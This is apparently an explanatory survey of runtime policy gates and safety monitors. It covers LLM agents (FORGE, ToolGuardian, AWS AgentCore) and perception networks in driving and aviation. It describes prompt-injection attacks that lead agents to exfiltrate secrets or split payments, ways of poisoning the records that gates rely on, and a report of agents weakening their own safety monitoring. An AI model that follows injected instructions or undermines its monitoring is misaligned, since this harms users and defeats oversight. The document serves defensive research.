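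An overly strict policy can prevent the agent from completing most ordinary tasks. For tasks in the messaging service Slack, the agent could contact only people and channels that the user had named, and open only links that the user had given. These rules reduced the success rate of attacks from 70.5% to zero, but they also reduced the agent's success rate on ordinary tasks from 90.5% to 14.3%, because users often want the agent to act on something it has to find first, such as an article that a colleague posted.

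Clauses that never become rules are harder to notice. In the retail test, 40 violations got past the gate, and 21 of them involved two clauses that NOMOS had not turned into rules. AgentSpec, an earlier system by Wang, Poskitt and Sun, uses rules that each consist of a trigger, a condition and a response. It has a similar weakness when a language model writes the rules. Yu and colleagues cite a precision of about 96% and a recall of about 71% for such rules in tests with embodied agents. The rules were usually right when they fired but missed nearly three in ten of the cases they should have caught.

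### When the gate needs judgement

Checking most of the airline policy requires more information than the tool call contains. *PolicyGuard* (2026) split the policy into 43 requirements and found that 29 depend on the conversation or on an earlier lookup. A gate that reads the database and keeps a record of the conversation can check many of these, but some need judgement. For example, travel insurance allows a cancellation only for certain reasons, and someone has to decide whether a customer who says "my mother isn't well" has given one of them. *LEANGUARD* (2026) therefore writes formal rules only for the part of each policy that can be enforced on tool calls, with 45 rules in total for airline, retail and telecoms.

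*Think Before You Act* (2026) uses code to check facts in the records, such as dates and amounts, and a separate model to answer yes-or-no questions about the conversation. The system acts on a "no" only if the model gives "yes" a probability of 5% or less. After two rejections, the agent's next proposal goes through unchecked. On the airline tasks, four of six agents succeeded in all three attempts more often with the checks, and two did so less often. The approach may still be useful, but it lacks the certainty that makes simple gates attractive.

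Im's study gives another reason to be cautious about using a model as the judge. Human annotators confirmed 11 forbidden writes in a sample of 120 conversations. The strongest model Im tried missed 6 of them when it judged the conversations without the policy. With the policy, it caught all 11 but also rejected 40 of the 55 conversations that were entirely correct.

### Harm spread over several calls

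A series of permitted calls can also add up to something harmful. In one of NOMOS's banking tests, the user only asked a question, but hidden instructions led the Llama agent to send $40,000 in four payments of $10,000. The payee was in the transaction history, so the gate allowed every payment. A limit of $10,000 per payment would also have allowed them. The gate would have needed to keep a running total, much as an insulin pump needs to track the insulin still active in the body.

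The calls can also involve different tools. *ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) describes an agent that reads records from a private database and then updates a project on GitHub, a website for sharing code. Each action is acceptable by itself, but together they can send private data to an outside service. A version of the paper's system without the rules about combinations still judged all 12 single-action scenarios correctly, but it got four of the eight multi-step scenarios wrong, each time by allowing a harmful one.

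Rules about an agent's earlier actions can cause many false alarms if the record is incomplete. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) applied five general rules to recorded conversations. One rule required approval before any irreversible action. The rules flagged 71.8% of 483 attacks in which each step looked ordinary, but also 29.3% of harmless AgentDojo runs. The AgentDojo recordings contained no approvals, so the rules flagged every risky type of action, such as payments.

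A gate can also fail because its records are wrong, as MEDIC's stop rules can. If the airline's database lists a basic-economy ticket as business class, the gate will allow changes that the policy forbids. Yu and colleagues point out that an attacker could exploit this reliance on records by sending a bank customer a small payment, which would put the attacker in the transaction history and so make them a permitted recipient.

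### FORGE: tracking where data came from

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes FORGE, a system that records how each action depends on earlier ones. It stores every message, tool call and result as a point in a graph, linked to whatever may have influenced it.

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise a document from a supplier. The document contains a hidden instruction to send company secrets to an outside address. The agent reads the document, opens a secret file and tries to send an email. A rule about emails alone can't distinguish this message from an ordinary one, but FORGE can apply rules such as these:

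```
an event is tainted if it comes from an untrusted source
    or depends on a tainted event
an event is sensitive if it comes from a secret source
    or depends on a sensitive event
block an email to an outside address
    if it is both tainted and sensitive
```

The email depends on both the supplier's document and the secret file, so FORGE blocks it. The rules still work with ten steps in between, because each event inherits the labels of the events it depends on. In a small test of this attack, an agent with only a warning in its prompt leaked the secret in all five trials. With FORGE, it leaked nothing and still completed the harmless version of the task every time.

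FORGE can't look inside the language model to find out which sentence influenced an email, so it treats everything in the conversation so far as a possible influence. Under the rules above, an agent that has read an untrusted page and a secret file can no longer email anyone outside, even about something unrelated to either.

This caution makes the agent less useful. On AgentDojo, Palumbo and colleagues used more flexible rules that also depended on what the user had asked for. Attack success fell from 14.1% to 0.9%, but success on ordinary tasks fell from 83.7% to 62.5%. Stricter rules, which prohibited important actions after any contact with untrusted text, reduced success on ordinary tasks to 33.2%.

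On the τ²-bench airline tasks, FORGE raised the average success rate of three of the best models of early 2026 from 74.7% to 81.5%. GPT-5.2 gained 14.5 percentage points, while Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 1.5.

Palumbo and colleagues prove that FORGE enforces its rules as long as it intercepts every relevant action and its records are accurate. The guarantee doesn't prevent harm that the policy itself allows. Attackers can target the records. Kekatos and colleagues found that a single planted line defeated a naive check of where data came from in 94–99% of the runs the check would otherwise have flagged. Tying each value to the specific lookup that produced it stopped this attack.

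### "Determinism is not the same as correctness"

Ravindran and Deochake give this warning about their own system, ToolGuardian. A deterministic gate is predictable and easy to audit, but if a rule is wrong, it makes the same mistake every time. All 20 of their test scenarios came out right with the full set of rules, and they accept that this doesn't show the rules are complete. They ask for four further kinds of test, which would work as follows for the basic-economy gate:

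- **Rule-coverage tests** make sure that the tests exercise every rule. An attempt to change a basic-economy flight would do this for the faulty gate, and the gate would pass.
- **Mutation tests**, which comma.ai also runs on openpilot's safety code, could delete the line about basic economy. If no unit test then fails, the unit tests are too weak.
- **Independently written scenarios** come from people who didn't write the rules. Someone who works at an airline's service desk would probably think of the cabin upgrade.
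- **Formal safety invariants** are conditions that must hold after any series of calls, such as "no booking has more than five passengers".

The independent scenarios seem most likely to expose a misunderstood policy, and they can take little work to write. In *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, a language model wrote 16 airline rules in a single step, and 33 hand-written test cases revealed one wrong verdict.

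### A commercial gate from Amazon

Companies can already buy this kind of protection. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, made its version generally available in March 2026 (*Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026). A gateway between the agent and its tools intercepts each request and allows or denies it. Customers can write their rules in Cedar, a language for access permissions, or describe them in English.

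AWS emphasises that the gateway runs outside the agent's code, so its decisions don't depend on how a developer built the agent. That separation is valuable given OpenAI's October 2026 report that some of its agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken their safety monitoring. But the gateway can only check calls that pass through it, so if a developer gives the agent another route to the same database, the agent can bypass the rules.

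AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* uses a refund tool as its example. Under the written requirements, only a user named John may process refunds, and refunds are limited to "$500 or less". The Cedar rule below them permits a refund if the username is John and the amount is *less than* 500. Unless another rule permits it, the gateway would therefore refuse a refund of exactly $500, which the written requirements allow. Testing the rule with a $500 refund would reveal the mistake.

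The rule also doesn't take earlier refunds into account, so the gateway would allow John's agent to pay the same customer $499 twice.

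## Experiments on what monitors catch and miss

A company that has tested its refund gate with one language model will probably keep the gate when it switches to a newer model. Terrosi and colleagues studied a similar case in simulated driving. They trained a driving network in stages, left its safety monitor unchanged, and measured the monitor's coverage at each stage.

### One monitor, five stages of training

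The network learned to drive by trial and error in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. The monitor had no learned parts and used a lidar that the network did not. It compared successive lidar scans to estimate how fast the car was approaching anything ahead, and triggered emergency braking if too little distance remained to brake.

The researchers saved the network at five stages and tested each version on the same 2,400 trips, which combined 150 routes, four levels of traffic and four random seeds. Each trip first ran without the monitor until the car crashed or arrived. The researchers then replayed it with the monitor, which could brake only in the last two seconds before a crash. They chose two seconds to allow time to detect the hazard and brake from the car's top speed of 50 km/h. Any earlier alert counted as a false alarm.

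Without this restriction, a false alarm could have slowed the car early in the trip, so that it never met the hazard. The restriction also means the monitor could prevent crashes but never cause one, so it looks better than a real monitor would.

These are the results in the lightest traffic:

| Stage of training | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes per km without the monitor | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.29 |
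| Share of crashes the monitor prevented | 76% | 76% | 69% | 72% | 57% |
| Crashes per km with the monitor | 0.228 | 0.120 | 0.205 | 0.151 | 0.125 |

Without the monitor, the fifth network crashed 42% less often than the second, but with the monitor it crashed slightly more often than the second. The reversal was clearer with twice as many vehicles on the road, where without the monitor the fifth network had 26% fewer crashes than the second, and with it 18% more.

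The paper gives no confidence intervals. The 4% difference in light traffic could easily be chance, but the fall in coverage from 76% to 57% is too large to be chance. Averaged over all four traffic levels, the monitored car had 13% more crashes at stage five than at stage two. That is probably a real difference between these two networks, though both came from a single training run. Even the best network drove very badly, crashing about every 3.4 km. Terrosi and colleagues present the result as proof that the effect can happen and make no claim about how common it is.

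This result undermines the convenient method of measuring the network's crash rate and the monitor's coverage separately, then multiplying the crash rate by the share of crashes that the monitor misses. Engineers who reused the second network's coverage figure for the fifth would have predicted an average of 0.107 crashes per km, 39% below the 0.174 in the simulations.

### How a better driver can leave the harder errors

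Terrosi and colleagues don't report coverage by type of crash, but the cause may be the same as in the steering example, where retraining removed the sudden jumps and added slow drifts. Suppose there are only two types of crash, and the monitor prevents 90% of those in which the car drives into something already in front of it, but only 20% of those in which something enters its path from the side at the last moment. The split between the types below is invented, but the totals are close to those measured for stages two and five in light traffic.

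| Crashes per 1,000 km | Earlier network | Later network |
|---|---|---|
| Obstacle ahead | 400 | 150 |
| Obstacle from the side | 100 | 140 |
| Total without the monitor | 500 | 290 |
| Prevented by the monitor | 380 | 163 |
| Remaining | 120 | 127 |
| Coverage | 76% | 56% |

Training eliminated 250 crashes of the first type, but the monitor would have prevented 225 of them anyway, so the monitored car had only 25 fewer crashes of this type. Training also added 40 crashes of the second type, and the monitor missed 32 of them.

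As long as the monitor's success rate for each type of crash stays the same, the monitored car can become less safe only if some type becomes more common, no matter how far overall coverage falls. This could happen if the network learns to drive more boldly. Engineers should therefore compare crash counts by type after each round of training, because a lower total can hide an increase in the type that the monitor handles badly.

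Terrosi and colleagues proposed repeating the study with better networks and a monitor that can cause accidents, but they don't appear to have published such a follow-up. They also asked what would happen if developers trained the network on the monitor's alerts. This training would probably remove mostly errors the monitor already catches, so the monitor's coverage would fall sharply. That drop is harmless unless other errors increase.

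### What counts as a hazard

Many monitors check a network's perception instead of its driving. Researchers can score these monitors by safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost, but the scores depend heavily on whether a hazard means an unusual image, a wrong output from the network or an actual accident. Guerin and colleagues showed this by scoring the same monitors in two ways.

In one of their tests, a simulated car used a network to detect pedestrians and braked if one appeared in a critical region ahead. Two hand-written checks stopped the car if the image had too little contrast or if the detections changed implausibly between frames. The researchers ran 53 tests of 220 frames each, disturbing the images in 12 ways, such as with smoke, sun flare and noise. In another test, a monitor used higher-resolution images to re-examine the emergency landing zones that a drone's network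 had proposed.

| Test | Hazard | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians | wrong detection in a frame | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 | 76% |
| Pedestrians | collision | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 | 50% |
| Landing | unsafe zone among those proposed | 0.805 | 0.195 | not scored | 80% |
| Landing | danger of the zone finally used | 0.108 | 0.212 | not scored | 34% |

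An availability cost of 0.065 per frame amounts to about 14 false alarms in a run of 220 frames. The first false alarm stopped the car for the rest of the run, so the car lost 80% of its driving time. The 50% coverage is a very rough estimate because only about eight runs would have ended in a collision, of which the monitor prevented about four. The 95% confidence interval is roughly 16% to 84%.

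In the landing test, the first score does not include the harm that false alarms cause. If the monitor rejects a safe zone and the drone has no other, the drone stops its motors and opens a parachute wherever it is, which may be over a road.

*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) applies the same three measures to a monitor made of learned fuzzy rules. Shared measures make results easier to compare only if the researchers also define a hazard the same way.

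### Are the monitors better than chance?

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* reports separate results for each monitor on an aircraft landing task. The network had to draw a box around the runway in each of 2,212 synthetic images. An image counted as a hazard if the network missed the runway or drew a box that didn't match it closely enough.

One monitor was a hand-written rule that rejected an image if the aircraft's distance, angles or attitude fell outside the limits for a normal landing approach. Another compared properties of the image, such as brightness, with those of the training images. A third checked for unusual values inside the network.

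| Monitor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Share of rejections that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.202 | 0 | – |
| Landing-approach rule | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 22% |
| Image properties | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 21% |
| Network's internal values | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 38% |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 24% |

The results in the last column, which follow from the other columns, are discouraging. The network was wrong on 20.2% of the images, so about 20% of a monitor's rejections would be correct if it rejected images at random. The first two monitors barely did better. Together, the three monitors rejected 41% of all images and caught 48% of the errors, whereas rejecting 41% of images at random would have caught 41% of the errors.

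The test is not an entirely fair measure of the landing-approach rule, which is meant to keep the network within the conditions its designers intended. The network may still work outside them. The rule is also easy to verify, but the test shows that staying within the intended conditions is a poor indicator of whether the network's output is correct. The rule also had access to the position data stored with each synthetic image, while a real aircraft would have to rely on imperfect sensors.

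### Checking a drone's view against a map

A map can provide the second source of information that simple range checks lack. *A Concept for Increasing Trustworthiness in Deep Learning Perception for UAS*, by Schmidt, Rüter and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center (DLR), proposes this for drones, or unmanned aircraft systems (UAS). The design checks one network that labels every pixel of an aerial image as street, building and so on, and another that detects people and vehicles.

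The check on the labelled image has three steps:

1. Satellite positioning can be wrong by up to 5 m, so the software slides the labelled image over a slightly larger piece of the map until it finds the best match.
2. It compares the image with the map pixel by pixel. A pixel whose label differs from the map gets a plausibility of 0.
3. A pixel whose label agrees gets a value between 0 and 1. The value is highest in the middle of an object and falls towards its edge, where such networks make more mistakes.

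People and vehicles aren't on the map, so the second check scores each detection by how likely it is given its surroundings. The researchers set the likelihoods by hand, and their examples are 80% for a person on a pavement and 10% for a person on a building. The score is the average likelihood over the relevant objects nearby, such as those within 3 m. A person on a pavement next to a building could therefore score (80% + 10%) / 2 = 45%, although that is a normal place to stand.

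The path planner receives these scores, but the design doesn't specify what it should do with low ones. If the planner ignored implausible detections, it might plan a path over a roofer at work, much as Uber's car delayed braking in case its prediction was wrong. Only objects the network has detected get a score, so the check can't reveal a person the network missed.

Outdated maps are a more basic problem. Schmidt and colleagues want the drone to notice changes since the map was made, such as a rebuilt house or a river that has moved after heavy rain. But where the river now covers a mapped meadow, the first check gives pixels a plausibility of 0 if the network correctly labels them as water, and passes them if it wrongly labels them as meadow. The researchers assume that aviation authorities can certify map data as trustworthy, but certification can't rule out changes since the survey.

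The paper presents a concept without numerical tests and leaves measurements and flight tests to future work. The concept's hazard coverage and false-alarm rate are therefore unknown, including when maps are out of date.

### Rules for taxiing along a runway

He, Schumann and Yu (2022), in *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components*, did run experiments, though mostly on the network and not on its monitor. Their network uses images from cameras on an aircraft's wings to estimate how far the aircraft is from the runway's centreline and how far its heading is off. A simple controller then steers the aircraft as it taxis. The monitor runs on R2U2, a tool that checks conditions over time as well as single values. Its rules include these:

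- The speed must be between 0 and 5 m/s while the aircraft taxis.
- A heading error of more than 10° must fall to 8° or less within about ten seconds.
- The network's heading estimate may leave its normal range only for less than two seconds.
- No more than three such lapses may occur in 20 seconds.

The time limits reduce false alarms because they give the controller time to correct brief errors, but they also delay the response. At 5 m/s with a steady heading error of 10°, the aircraft drifts almost 9 m sideways in ten seconds.

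A more serious weakness of the heading rule is that it relies on the network's own estimate of the heading error. If the network estimates that the aircraft is pointing straight down the runway while it is drifting left, the rule does not flag the error. The monitor did not use GPS or a runway map, which could expose the error, but He and colleagues note that a more realistic study would include them.

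To choose limits for the rules, the researchers ran the taxiing system in the flight simulator X-Plane under varying conditions. They counted a run as successful if the aircraft stayed within a chosen distance of the centreline. With that distance set at 40 feet (12 m), the success rate was satisfactory only between about 9 a.m. and 1 p.m. Images taken earlier in the day were darker than those in training, and afternoon images included the aircraft's shadow. A rule limiting the system to those hours would be easy to verify, but it would prevent the system from being used for most of the day.

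They also simulated dirt on the lens as a black square. In many parts of the image it made no difference, but near the horizon or close to the front wheel it could make the system fail. The monitor compares the position of any dirt with a map of the sensitive regions so that it doesn't shut the network down for a harmless spot. The sensitive regions depend on how the network was trained, so engineers would have to find them again after retraining.

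He and colleagues don't report how many dangerous runs the monitor stopped or how often it raised a false alarm. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* describes another simulated taxiing study, by Cofer and colleagues, in which monitoring prevented every runway exit that the network would have caused. That kind of result is much more useful, though it applies only to the situations tested.

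### Recordings, injected faults, simulators and the road

Each common way to test a monitor leaves out something important:

| Method | Are the errors realistic? | Does it show what happens after an alarm? | Does it count the misses? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replayed recordings | yes | no | if people label the recordings |
| Injected faults | if they resemble real faults | if the system keeps running | yes |
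| Simulation | if the simulator resembles the real world | yes | yes |
| Field records | yes | yes, but not what would have happened without it | mainly those that cause visible harm |

Recordings are easy to reuse after every change, but they can't show how the car would behave if the monitor made it brake. In the pedestrian test, the monitor looked good frame by frame but made the car nearly useless in a running simulation. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* likewise cites work in which simulation revealed safety violations that tests on stored data had missed.

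Many published tests are even further from real use. Of the 16 monitors in an overview by Schotschneider and colleagues, eight were tested on MNIST (handwritten digits) or CIFAR-10 (tiny photographs). A monitor that can recognise an unfamiliar digit may not help much with a half-hidden pedestrian.

Simulation is the best way to measure coverage, but simulators always differ from the real world. *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (2026) addresses part of this gap for Autoware, an open-source driving program. The researchers proved that a simplified model of the controller reaches its target, and used a monitor to check that the real program stays close enough to the model for the proof to apply. They then tested whether their results held in a second simulator that models the vehicle more accurately. This is a sensible precaution, although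 two simulators can omit the same hazard.

Field records contain the errors that matter most, but once a car has braked, nobody can observe whether it would have crashed. A manufacturer could address this by recording the scene and replaying it in simulation without the braking.

Records can be especially misleading if the monitor produces them. *LabGuard* (2026) turns written laboratory rules into monitors for simulated robots with learned controllers. The intervention rate was at most 0.5% on every task, which the paper takes as confirmation that the monitors cause no needless interventions. But a monitor that missed every hazard would also have a low rate. In the main tests, the safety layer also logged the violations, so a hazard that no rule covers would not appear in the log. Only one test, on pouring, checked the outcome independently.

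### Faults that nobody thought of

Fault injection, which researchers have also used on insulin controllers, gives precise figures because the tester knows what went wrong and when, but the figures apply only to the kinds of fault the tester chose. Often the same people choose the faults and write the rules, so anything they overlooked is missing from both the tests and the rules, and full code coverage can't reveal it.

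Suppose that known kinds of fault cause 70 of every 100 dangerous errors, and that the monitor stops 95% of these but only 30% of the rest. A test with known faults gives a coverage of 95%, while the true figure is

0.7 × 95% + 0.3 × 30% = 75.5%.

The gap can grow as the network improves. If retraining eliminates 90% of the known errors, the monitor stops only about 42% of all remaining errors, but the same test still gives 95%.

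Injected faults also tend to be conspicuous. In the runway benchmark, the monitor of image properties rejected every image with strong added noise, so a test using only that noise would have shown no remaining hazard. The same monitor caught only 16% of the errors on images with a medium frosted-glass effect and 20% on ordinary images.

Monitors can also miss faults they were not designed to catch. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) injected random errors into a simulated car's high-level commands, such as its target lane and speed. Checks on the car's immediate physical safety were not enough to keep it on its mission, and a test that counted only collisions would not have revealed this, because a command can be wrong without putting the car in immediate danger.

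Testers can better estimate how a monitor will handle unforeseen faults by holding back whole categories of fault. For example, one team writes the rules and sets the thresholds without access to any images with fog or dirt on the lens, and another team then tests the monitor on those images. If coverage drops from 95% on the familiar categories to 40% on the new ones, the lower figure is the better estimate for unforeseen faults. It may still be too high, because the test includes only faults that somebody thought of.
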